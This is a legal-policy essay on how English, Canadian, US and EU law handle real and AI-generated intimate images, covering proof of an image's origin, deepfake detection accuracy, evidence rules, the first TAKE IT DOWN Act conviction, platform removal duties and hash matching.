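When a single offence covers both real and AI-generated images, the prosecutor does not have to prove which kind an image is. If a man in England posts a nude picture of his former partner, his guilt does not depend on whether a camera or a program produced it, although a judge may want to know when choosing the sentence.

Canada's single offence requires a little more proof, because its definition treats recordings and synthetic images separately. A prosecutor who doesn't know which one the picture is can try to prove both that the woman expected privacy if it is a recording and that people would probably mistake it for a recording if it is synthetic. A juror who accepts both can be sure that the picture is an intimate image without knowing how it was made. In *R v Thatcher* (1987), a murder case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that jurors may convict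 without agreeing on how the accused committed the offence. A jury divided about a picture's origin could therefore probably convict too.

American federal law has parallel offences for real and AI-generated images, and each requires different evidence about where the image came from. Prosecutors must choose one or charge both. Charging both leaves the choice to the jury, but to convict, all twelve jurors must agree on every element of at least one count.

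If an offence covers only synthetic images, the prosecutor must prove that the image is synthetic. For the English creation offence in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, that means proving beyond reasonable doubt that the picture is not simply a photograph of the person. The best evidence usually comes from outside the picture, such as the clothed photograph that the maker started from, a nudification app on his phone, or the prompts he typed. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes charges that federal prosecutors in New York announced in May 2026 against a 20-year-old Texan. He allegedly turned graduation pictures from a high school yearbook into sexual images, which could be compared with the yearbook to see what had changed.

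### Whether doubt about origin leads to acquittal

Doubt about an image's origin is most useful to someone accused of an offence that covers only synthetic images. For example, police might find on a man's laptop a realistic nude picture of his colleague that he has never shown to anyone. When prosecutors charge him with creating it, he says that she sent it to him two years ago. Keeping an authentic picture that another adult willingly sent is not an offence in England, so the court must acquit him if his story might be true. The colleague can testify that she never sent it, and an examiner can look for traces of editing on the laptop. If he has wiped the laptop, the case may depend on whose word the court believes.

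Arguing that a picture is fake is a weaker defence when real and forged images fall under parallel offences, because the argument gives the jury a reason to convict on the forgery count. It succeeds only if the evidence is evenly balanced. If jurors are certain that the accused published either a real picture or a forgery, but not which, they should acquit him of both offences. Prosecutors once had the same difficulty with witnesses who contradicted themselves under oath, because they had to prove which statement was false. In 1970 Congress passed a perjury law under which an indictment need not specify the false statement. A similar clause would solve the problem for intimate images, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't have one.

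The Act's loose drafting partly makes up for this. The U.S. Congress put the word "authentic" in the heading of the offence for real images but not among its elements. A prosecutor could therefore argue that this offence covers any intimate picture obtained or created despite the depicted person's expectation of privacy. The definition of a forgery may also cover real photographs that software has processed. If a court accepted either reading, doubt about an image's origin would matter much less, but one of the two offences would become nearly redundant, which courts try to avoid.

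Legislators could also make the accused prove an image's origin, as Congress did in 2003 for sexual pictures of children. But a single offence covering both real and AI-generated images removes the need to prove origin without shifting the burden of proof.

### How well people and software can tell

This matters more because jurors probably cannot recognise a generated picture by looking at it. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a study of 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, who sorted 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into authentic and AI-generated. They did slightly worse than chance overall, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. Legal training did not help, and participants were most confident about the type of material they judged worst.

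Participants also too often accepted synthetic images as genuine and dismissed genuine video as fake. If jurors made the same errors under parallel offences, they would tend to put a generated still under the authentic count and a real video under the forgery count. Witness testimony and phone records should help jurors, but they would then be relying on that evidence rather than on their own ability to recognise a fake.

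*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Microsoft study, from 2025, in which people did slightly better, identifying AI-generated images correctly 62% of the time. The two studies used different pictures, and generators improved between them, so the gap may not mean much. The difference hardly matters in a criminal court, since a witness who is wrong about two times in five can't prove an image's origin beyond reasonable doubt.

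Zhang and colleagues report that detection software copes badly with common post-processing, the ordinary changes made to a file after its creation. Intimate images usually reach the police after people have cropped them, taken screenshots of them or sent them through a messaging app that compresses them. Tests on old fakes also overstate how well a detector works. In 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on material that had circulated online in 2024. The image detectors scored 45% lower than on older test sets, on a standard measure of how well they separate fake from real. The 2024 fakes are now old too, and an accuracy figure applies only to the generators and file types tested.

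Even a good detector misclassifies some images. Suppose the police hold 1,000 intimate images of unknown origin, of which 700 are synthetic and 300 are real. Their detector correctly flags 90% of the synthetic images as synthetic, but also flags 10% of the real ones.

| | Synthetic | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 30 | 660 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

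Of the 660 flagged images, 95% are synthetic. Of the 340 that the detector does not flag, 21% are synthetic.

Courts don't put a percentage on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and some jurors might think 95% is enough. But prosecutors who relied on the flag alone would be wrong about the origin of 30 of the 660 images. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence, and prosecutors who used it to prove that a picture was authentic would be wrong in about one case in five.

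The 95% also depends on how many of the images were synthetic. The detector flags synthetic images nine times as often as real ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an image is synthetic by nine. Odds of 7 to 3 become 21 to 1. If only 200 of the 1,000 images were synthetic, the odds would start at 1 to 4 and rise to 9 to 4, so only 69% of flagged images would be synthetic. Nobody knows the proportion in a real police caseload, and an expert who testified that the detector is "90% accurate" would not be telling the jury how likely it is that the picture in the case is fake.

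Other evidence also affects how likely it is that an image is AI-generated. An AI-detection flag, a nudification app on the suspect's phone and the matching clothed photograph could together leave no reasonable doubt, but the photograph would persuade a jury without the flag.

If prosecutors with parallel offences relied on the detector to charge all 1,000 images, they would charge 100 under the wrong offence, treating 30 real images as forgeries and 70 synthetic ones as authentic. Under a single offence covering both, none of those mistakes would affect guilt.

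### The accused who guessed wrong

People who share images are no better than jurors at recognising fakes, so some defendants will have made an honest mistake. This rarely helps them under England's sharing offence. A man who forwards a real nude of a colleague, thinking it is AI-generated, is mistaken about the picture but not about her consent. The harder case is someone who thinks the woman herself is invented, which is an easy mistake now that generated models are common on social media. He doesn't believe that she consents, because he doesn't think she exists. On a literal reading, he commits the offence unless the court accepts that he had a reasonable excuse, which it probably should if nothing about the picture suggested a real person.

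In the United States, a mistake about whether an image is real can matter more, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not make clear whether "knowingly" applies to the fact that an image is a forgery. A defendant who published a forgery he believed was real would rely on *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994). In that case, the Supreme Court held that "knowingly" in a law on sexual films of minors also applied to the performers' age, although the grammar suggested otherwise.

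The prosecutor would reply that the Court wanted to protect people who would be innocent if the facts were as they believed, and that this man would usually have been guilty of the offence for authentic images. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state criminal laws, a person cannot rely on a mistake if he would have been guilty of another offence had the facts been as he believed. The Code does not bind federal courts, but its rule is a sensible one for them to follow.

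Someone who makes the opposite mistake and publishes a real photograph believing it to be fake may have a better defence. He will say he had no reason to think the woman expected privacy, because he believed the scene never happened. The detection studies make his mistake more believable. They also help the prosecutor, since a person who knows that nobody can tell real from fake has good reason to consider that the picture might be real and taken in private. The forgery offence is a poor fit because the picture is real, and Congress did not criminalise attempts at either offence.

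### The first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio announced on 7 April 2026 that James Strahler, 37, had pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). The Office believes he was the first person convicted under the Act.

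Between December 2024 and June 2025, Strahler harassed at least six women with messages that included nude pictures of them, some real and some AI-generated. He made pornographic videos that showed one woman having sex with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He told the women's mothers that he would circulate explicit images of their daughters unless they sent him nude photographs of themselves. He also put the faces of boys from his community into sexual videos. His phone had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models. He posted over 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse, and investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on the phone.

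The charges largely avoided the need to prove whether each image was real or fake. According to Beck, the indictment contained one count of publishing forgeries, two of cyberstalking, and one for the material showing children. It had no count under the Act's offence for authentic images, although Strahler had also sent real ones. Cyberstalking covers a course of harassment whatever the messages contain, so the prosecutors could rely on both real and fake pictures without sorting them. The forgery count could cover only what he published after the Act became law on 19 May 2025.

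Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in September. The forgery count carried at most two years, so at least 13 came from the other charges. For a campaign this severe, the new offence added little to the sentence prosecutors could already seek. It matters more for someone who posts a single fake and never contacts the victim, because cyberstalking law would probably not apply.

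The evidence against Strahler was also unusually strong. He had admitted to the local police that he sent the messages, and he never contested the images' origin at a trial. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported that experts warn such cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute. A maker who uses one app and then deletes it leaves much less evidence.

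If he had gone to trial, he might have argued that the Act did not apply, because it covers only convincing forgeries. Beck reports that the first woman to go to the police thought the sexual images looked glossy and mismatched, and that the body was not like hers, so her evidence might have helped her harasser. Prosecutors could have answered that the test concerns a reasonable viewer, not someone who knows what her own body looks like.

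The same woman recognised some of the nude pictures as ones she had taken herself. Others, which she had never seen before, showed her changing her clothes or using the toilet. A victim in that position can testify that she did not pose, but not whether somebody hid a camera in her home or generated the scene, so a prosecutor who had to prove the pictures' origin would need more than her testimony.

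### The liar's dividend and the rules of evidence

An accused person can also dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend". The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such claims work in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read about real political scandals and possible responses from the politicians involved. Falsely calling a story misinformation won politicians more support than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video.

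Their participants took part before convincing video generators were widely available. Video may no longer be much protection, since people in the study on Legal Theory Blog too readily dismissed genuine video as fake. But those people were asked to look for fakes, and neither study shows how jurors react to a denial from someone with an obvious reason to lie.

A single offence covering both real and AI-generated images removes much of the advantage of calling the picture fake, because that is no defence. But the accused can still claim that somebody forged the screenshots, chat messages or voicemails that connect him to the picture. Prosecutors who rely on that material have to answer this claim as they would in any other trial.

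American courts currently set a low bar for admitting an image of unknown origin. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party only needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an exhibit is what the party says it is. A fake nude can therefore count as authentic if the prosecutor offers it as the picture that the accused posted. After a judge admits it, the jury must still find every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

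The federal judiciary's evidence committee has drafted an additional rule, 901(c), for suspected deepfakes. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out its two steps:

1. The party who calls an exhibit an AI fabrication must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree.
2. The party offering the exhibit must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

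The first step stops a defendant from putting the prosecution to great expense just by saying "deepfake". The draft's explanatory note adds that judges can already control broader attempts to make jurors distrust everything. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing linked it to the messages in that case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the judge set aside the verdict for the defence.

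The draft has two weaknesses in intimate-image cases. First, it applies only to fabrication by generative AI. If a party can show that a screenshot is false but not that AI made it, the screenshot has to meet only the ordinary low standard. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal indictment in Texas that rested on audiovisual material fabricated by an informant. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and nobody has established whether the informant used AI. Second, challenging an exhibit can be expensive. Since people can't spot fakes by eye, the challenger will often need an expert just to get past the first step, and a wealthy defendant can pay for one more easily than a victim who is suing without a lawyer.

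Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose a lower threshold (also summarised on Legal Theory Blog), under which a specific reason to suspect AI would be enough to make the other side prove authenticity. Courts would also routinely check the file's history and use technical screening. This would help honest people challenge forged exhibits, but it would also help dishonest people who can think of a plausible reason to challenge real ones. The draft's stricter first step protects victims better when their real evidence is under attack, but worse when the accused has forged evidence against them.

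Another proposal, Rule 707, would govern AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, including the result of a deepfake detector. Under the version that Furman's committee revised in May 2026, the party would have to show that the method was reliable and reliably applied, and would ordinarily need an expert to do so. The judge would consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, which matters when a detector's makers tested it on clean files but the exhibit is a compressed screenshot. Rule 702, on expert testimony, already applies when an expert relies on a detector. Rule 707 would close the gap that remains when a police officer runs the program and reads out the score but cannot explain it.

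Neither rule is close to taking effect. The committee decided in May not to amend Rule 901 for now and to keep the draft ready in case courts need it. One reason was a survey in which 15 of 931 judges reported any deepfake issue, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The committee also held back Rule 707, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it could not take effect for more than three years. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

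The survey is reasonable evidence that lawyers seldom accuse each other of using deepfakes. Fakes may still reach court more often than judges report, because judges can report only the ones that somebody noticed. The Texas fabrication came to light only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

### When the victim has to show that a picture is false

Where a law depends on an image's origin, the victim often has to do the work of proving it, as Cara Hunter did when she searched for the original film. In a civil claim, the victim formally bears the burden of proof. Under the DEFIANCE bill, a woman suing over a forgery would have to show that it falsely represents her or what she did. The civil standard is more likely than not, so a flag from the detector in the illustrative example would be enough. But 70 of the 700 synthetic images would get no flag, and the women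 in them would need other evidence.

Proving that a nude image is fake can be intrusive for the woman it depicts. If nobody can find the source photograph, the clearest way to show that the body isn't hers may be to compare it with her own, for instance by pointing to a scar or birthmark missing from the picture. She might then have to describe her body to the police, the accused man's lawyers and a judge.

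The offence for authentic images creates a similar problem for a woman whose real photograph has leaked. To prove that she expected privacy, she normally has to confirm in public that the picture is real, even though she might have preferred to leave people unsure. Under England's sharing offence, neither woman has to say whether the picture is real. Each can say that it appears to show her and that she did not agree to anyone sharing it.

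Under these laws, a conviction for sharing doesn't establish that the picture was fake, and some victims want that finding more than they want the offender punished. If the evidence is clear, the judge can say when passing sentence that the picture was fake. Otherwise, English defamation law may serve a victim better, at least if she can afford to sue. It presumes that a damaging statement is untrue, so a person who posted the picture as real would have to prove that it was real.

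## Removing images without judging whether they are real

Courts take months to convict someone or to find that an image is fake. Most victims want the image taken down sooner than that. Usually only the platform can remove it in time, and it has to act without a jury, an expert witness or access to the suspect's laptop.

### A removal request in the United States

Section 3 of the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to act on removal requests since 19 May 2026. It applies to websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly host what their users post, and to any service that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate imagery. Broadband providers and email services are exempt. In an explainer for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan expect the section to cover messaging and gaming platforms as well as social media.

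The person shown, or someone she authorises, has to send the platform a written request. The U.S. Congress listed what it must contain:

1. a physical or electronic signature;
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture;
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform check this;
4. contact details.

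Nothing on the list concerns whether the image is real or AI-generated. A woman can use the same wording for a leaked photograph or a generated one, without admitting in writing that the picture is real or proving that the body isn't hers.

The platform then has to remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving the request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". A moderator can do all of this without judging whether the picture is real. If the poster says it shows an AI-generated model who doesn't exist, the moderator has to decide whether it shows the woman who complained. That means comparing faces, which is much easier than detecting a fake.

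Section 3 never uses the term "digital forgery". It refers only to an "intimate visual depiction", a phrase Congress borrowed from the 2022 law on civil claims, and that law's definition fits a nudified photograph poorly. But the criminal part of the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so a duty to remove intimate visual depictions should cover digital forgeries too. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that enforces section 3, takes this view. On the day enforcement began, it told businesses that people must be able to get such images taken down whether "real or fake" (FTC, 2026).

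The duty to remove pictures covers more than the offence of posting them, because section 3 leaves out the offence's tests of realism, public exposure, public concern and harm. A platform may therefore have to remove an openly labelled fake, or a real photograph from a nudist beach, even though posting it was not a crime.

Like the offences, the section protects only people who appear in the image. If the film in Cara Hunter's case was an unaltered recording of a stranger, the stranger could have sent a valid request but Hunter could not. A platform that removed the film anyway would face little legal risk, because the Act protects it from claims over good-faith removals even if the image turns out to be lawful.

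### What the FTC has done

A platform that does not reasonably comply faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Section 3 gives victims no right to sue the platform, so they depend on the FTC to act. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, and its chairman wrote beforehand to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. Each complaint can list up to five images on one platform.

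The day after enforcement began, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, saying they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The template letter states that it is not a formal finding of a violation and asks the company to contact the FTC within 48 hours.

Nudification tools were odd first targets because each picture is made for one customer, who then posts it somewhere else, so the victim often has nothing to ask the tool's maker to remove. The agency's legal theory is also untested. Such a site doesn't obviously host a forum for its users, so the FTC may have to show that the site regularly makes non-consensual images available. The letters may still have frightened some of the companies, but they are little guide to how the FTC would treat a large social network that missed the deadline.

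None of the FTC's May announcements reports a lawsuit or a fine. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still explained to victims what to do if a platform hadn't responded within 48 hours. A penalty case against a mainstream platform would settle several questions about the section, most importantly what counts as an identical copy.

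### The British and European duties

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds the UK's version to the Online Safety Act 2023. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes the duty as ministers proposed it in March. A service that hosts users' posts must have proportionate systems designed to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours. Search engines must stop showing it in their results, which the American section probably doesn't require. The person reporting must identify the content, give contact details, and declare that it is an intimate image shared unlawfully and that they are its subject or are acting for the subject.

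The British duty gives the platform more room to refuse. It does not apply if the platform considers that the content is not "intimate image content", or that the report did not come from the person shown or her representative. Intimate image content is anything that amounts to the English offence of sharing an intimate image without consent. That offence covers real and synthetic images in the same words, so the platform normally has no reason to ask whether an image is real.

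The offence has exemptions, though, and because of the one for photographs taken in public places, a moderator handling a report under British law may have to consider whether a picture is real, which an American moderator does not. A platform could decline to remove a real photograph from a nudist beach under this exemption, but a generated one qualifies only if the person who shared it reasonably believed it was real.

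The UK government says that a company that ignores the duty could have to pay up to a tenth of its qualifying worldwide revenue or have its service blocked in Britain. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), a law firm's guide, adds that ignoring a binding decision about intimate images by Ofcom, the regulator, can be a crime. Neither the guide nor the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives a date when platforms must start meeting the 48-hour limit.

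The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to platforms of every size since February 2024, and it covers every sort of illegal content. Anyone may send a notice. It must explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location, and normally include the sender's name and email address. The platform has to decide in a timely, diligent and objective way, but the Act sets no number of hours. (India's rules of 2026, by contrast, allow much less than two days.)

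The European Act does not define what is illegal but relies on other EU law and on national law. The sender of a notice can therefore leave aside whether an image is real only if the underlying law treats real and fake images alike. In a country with separate offences for photographs and fakes, the sender may have to explain which one applies. The EU directive on violence against women should narrow the differences between national laws once member states have implemented it. It also requires them to let their authorities order the removal of the images it covers, but its wording on fakes mentions only sexual activities. If somebody nudifies a woman's holiday photograph, she may still have to rely on other grounds, such as data protection law.

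### How hash matching works

A removal duty would be of little use if the victim had to find every copy herself. Platforms find copies with hashes, which are short strings of digits that a program computes from files. The same file always produces the same hash, so a platform can use it to recognize copies.

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. It can find an exact copy of a file but misses the same picture after a messaging app has compressed it. A perceptual hash describes roughly how the picture looks. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, is a well-documented example. It works like this:

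1. The program converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels.
2. It measures the broad patterns of light and dark, ignoring fine detail, and keeps 256 of these measurements.
3. It writes 1 for each measurement above the median and 0 for each one below, which gives a string of 256 digits.
4. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their strings differ.

Facebook suggested treating two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in 31 or fewer of the 256 digits. The hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about 128. Compression or slight resizing changes only a few digits, so the copy still matches, but heavy cropping or mirroring can change enough of them to prevent a match.

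None of these steps depends on whether the picture is real, and nobody needs to look at it. StopNCII.org, run by the British charity behind the Revenge Porn Helpline, uses this method to protect victims' privacy. An adult selects the image on her phone, the software computes the hash there, and only the hash leaves the phone. Participating companies then look for matches on their services. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service for pictures of people under 18.

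The American Act requires only part of what this technology can do. Platforms must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies", and the words "known" and "identical" both limit the duty. A copy that the platform has never noticed is arguably not known, although a duty to identify copies would be pointless if it covered only those already identified. The FTC's guide for businesses interprets this in the victim's favour, saying that platforms must find duplicates and that the victim need not report them. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, also refers simply to "duplicates".

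"Identical" is harder to interpret broadly. It could mean the same file or the same picture. A court would probably include a compressed copy, since it looks the same, but a cropped screenshot with somebody's comment across the top is more doubtful. A new picture of the same woman in a different pose is not a copy, and its hash would not match, because a hash records the arrangement of light and dark in one picture, not who is in it. Someone with a leaked photograph can only repost that photograph, cropped or not, while someone with an image generator can produce a new picture with a new hash in seconds.

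Britain's duty is worded more broadly, covering content that is "the same, or substantially the same" as the reported picture. That should include a cropped screenshot. It may also include a second image made by the same nudification tool from the same holiday photograph, if the pose and background have hardly changed, but it is unlikely to include a new scene. EU law is similar. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a defamation case, the EU's highest court allowed national courts to order a platform to remove posts equivalent to one already found unlawful, provided the platform did not have to assess each one afresh.

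Looser matching also catches more innocent pictures. A nudification tool may change only the clothed part of a woman's holiday photograph, so the fake and the original could have similar perceptual hashes. A system set to catch near matches might then remove her own photograph along with the fake. Matching only identical files avoids this mistake but misses more copies.

Software that recognises the victim's face would catch images of new scenes, which hash matching misses. She would have to give the platform a biometric record of herself, and the platform would have to scan other people's faces to find hers. The software would also flag intimate pictures that she chose to post. None of the laws compared here requires platforms to use it.

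The FTC's guide only suggests using hashes to stop removed pictures from reappearing, and sharing the hashes with StopNCII.org. In Britain, the 2026 Act goes further and requires ministers to designate a registry of intimate images. The government's factsheet names the Revenge Porn Helpline as a possible choice. After an evaluation, ministers may make regulations requiring internet companies to share hashes with the registry. Osborne Clarke says the regulations could also require companies to take down whatever the registry lists, with penalties of up to £3 million. Ofcom separately proposed adding hash matching for intimate images to its codes of practice and, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, brought its decision forward to May 2026.

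### From the first report to a new variant

Suppose a man posts an AI-generated nude of his former partner on a photo-sharing site on a Sunday. Another user copies it the same day, and a third posts a cropped screenshot. The former partner finds the original and reports it at 10 a.m. on Monday. The table shows what happens to the pictures over the week, assuming that every platform does the minimum and that the British duty is in force in the form ministers proposed.

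| Picture | US, section 3 | UK duty | EU notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | Gone by 10 a.m. Wednesday | Gone by 10 a.m. Wednesday | No fixed deadline |
| The exact copy | Reasonable efforts, same deadline | Same deadline | Usually needs its own notice |
| The cropped screenshot | Doubtful | Probably the same deadline | Usually needs its own notice |
| The original file, posted again on Friday | Probably needs a new request | Unclear without the registry | Needs a new notice |
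| A new scene, generated and posted on Saturday | Needs a new request | Needs a new report | Needs a new notice |
| The original, posted on another site on Saturday | Needs a request to that site | Needs a report to that site, unless the registry covers it | Needs a notice to that site |

A weakness of the US Take It Down Act is that it requires a platform to look for copies of an image within 48 hours of a removal request, but not to keep looking afterwards. In his letter to the large platforms, the FTC's chairman described preventing later copies as something for them to "consider".

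The three laws give the same result on Saturday. If the man posts five new scenes, each as the last comes down, and the site takes the full 48 hours to remove each one, a picture of her will be online for ten days without the site missing a deadline, and she will have written five requests. The site could end this by closing his account, which most sites' rules would allow, but the removal duty does not require it. Victims of a persistent offender therefore also need a criminal charge or a court order, which deals with the offender directly.

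### An audit of X

The best evidence that a legal duty speeds up removal predates the American duty to remove intimate images. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringements. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

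X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement and none of those reported as non-consensual nudity, a difference that chance cannot explain. The obvious explanation is the law. In the United States, a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from damages, while in 2024 it risked almost nothing by ignoring a report of non-consensual nudity. The study was small and covered one platform. The women in the images also did not exist, so a moderator could not have matched the complaint to a real person. That might explain some of the inaction, but not why X acted on the copyright reports, whose claims were no easier to check.

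Copyright is a poor substitute for a removal duty because it depends on who made the picture. A woman usually owns the copyright in a selfie, but a former partner who filmed her owns the copyright in his film. US law gives no copyright in an image that software generated without human authorship, and the victim would not own the copyright even if there were one. She may own the copyright in the clothed selfie that someone fed into a nudification tool, and could complain on that basis if she could identify the selfie. Under Section 3, she does not have to settle these questions. Repeating the audit now would show whether platforms also remove images as quickly under Section 3 as they did after copyright complaints.

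### What happened after a large site closed

Many deepfakes appear on sites whose operators have little wish to remove them. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines three websites that host deepfakes alongside other material, and how activity on them changed after two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Its operators said that a critical service provider had withdrawn. The events were too close together to separate their effects, so the study treats them as one.

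The researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on the message board 4chan and on two pornographic sites, which they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened otherwise. For each section devoted to fakes, they combined ordinary pornographic sections of the same site, weighted to match the fake section's activity before 28 April as closely as possible. They then compared the fake section with this mixture over the following 23 weeks. To see how unusual a gap was, they repeated the exercise with each ordinary section in place of the fake one and ranked the results.

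| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | New posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | New posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | New posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 |
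| 4chan, requests | New posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 |

A rank of first out of 27 would arise by chance about 3.7% of the time. For 4chan, which had only ten sections to compare, the lowest possible figure is 10%, which is weak evidence on its own. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the period of interest. People on Website B chose their own tags, so some of the growth under "AI-generated" may be posts that would previously have been tagged differently.

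The rise on Website A began in mid-March, before the vote. Users may have been anticipating the law, or they may have been responding to a 16 March deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. When the researchers moved the starting date back to that deadline, the gap in posts barely changed, at 762.7 a week. They conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites rather than reducing it.

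Another problem with the comparison is that the American law covers real images too. In some of the ordinary sections on Website A, people share material from paid sites such as OnlyFans, and they too had reason to worry about the Act. If some of them stopped, the comparison group shrank, which makes the growth in fakes look larger than it was. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro assume that the Act mainly affected the sections for fakes, but this is less plausible for a law that treats both kinds of image alike than for one aimed only at deepfakes.

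The study's data end more than seven months before platforms had to accept removal requests, so it cannot show whether the requests work, but it does show where they are likely to fail. The researchers found no sign that any of the three sites was taking material down. They read the text of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board and classified 86.1% as requests for synthetic intimate images. The people targeted were often girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates. A woman may never learn that a thread about her exists, and a system that relies on complaints will not help her until she makes one.

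Governments need other tools against sites like these. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to block a site, and TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that American prosecutors took over several domains in June. The displacement figures suggest that people will look for replacement sites. But a picture on an obscure forum reaches fewer of a victim's colleagues than the same picture on Instagram, so removing it from mainstream platforms can reduce the harm even if the total number of fakes keeps rising.

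### Objections to a 48-hour rule

Some supporters of the criminal offences have criticised the removal duty. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American organisation that had campaigned for years to make non-consensual intimate imagery a federal crime, warned in 2025 that people could easily misuse the duty. The easiest way is to file a false report. For example, a rival could report an adult performer's own videos, or a politician could report an unflattering photograph. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the bill for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

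American copyright law has some protection against false removal requests. The sender must declare under penalty of perjury that she is authorised to act for the copyright owner, and a sender who knowingly lies about infringement can be liable for damages. Section 3 requires only a signed statement of good faith and sets no penalty for a false one. Congress could add a penalty without slowing honest requests, but it would have to cover only deliberate lies, because a victim who fears punishment for an honest mistake may not report.

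The second complaint is that the person who posted the picture has no right to answer. Under copyright law, the poster can send a counter-notice, and the platform normally restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the copyright owner sues. Section 3 has no such step, and it doesn't require the platform to tell the poster that it has removed the picture. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must give the poster reasons and, unless they are small, let him challenge the decision. They must also suspend people who often send plainly unfounded notices.

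The usual reply is that a lawful post can go back up next week, but nobody can undo a week in which a classmate's nude was public. For most pictures, that is a good reason to remove first and hear the appeal later, but it doesn't justify denying appeals altogether. An appeal could also ignore whether the image is real. The poster could argue that the woman consented, that the picture does not show her, or that it is news. The argument that the picture is "only AI" should not succeed, and a platform that accepted it would have to judge which images are real.

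Even honest platforms will remove too much, because refusing a request is riskier than complying. Suppose a platform is 99% sure a request is bogus. If the FTC penalised every breach in full, leaving the picture up would cost the platform $531 on average, or 1% of the $53,088 penalty. Removing it costs almost nothing. The true risk is much lower, since the agency cannot pursue every breach and the Act punishes only a failure to comply reasonably. But a moderator with thousands of requests and two days to answer them still has little reason to leave the picture up.

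Britain's rule reduces this pressure by letting a provider decline a report it considers wrong, and ministers can ask for more evidence if people abuse the system. But a reluctant platform can use the same freedom to turn down real victims. In Australia, a public regulator decides instead. The eSafety Commissioner can order a service to remove an intimate image, altered or not, within 24 hours. A regulator has less reason than a platform to remove too much, but it can handle far fewer cases.

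Removal duties are hardest to apply to encrypted messaging. The American Act exempts email but not private messaging, and the FTC's guide lists messaging among the services the Act may cover. On a service with end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation can read it, so the company cannot search for copies of a reported picture. Critics fear that the duty will push companies to weaken encryption, or to have the user's phone check each picture against a list of hashes before sending it. The same check could later be used to search for other things a government dislikes.

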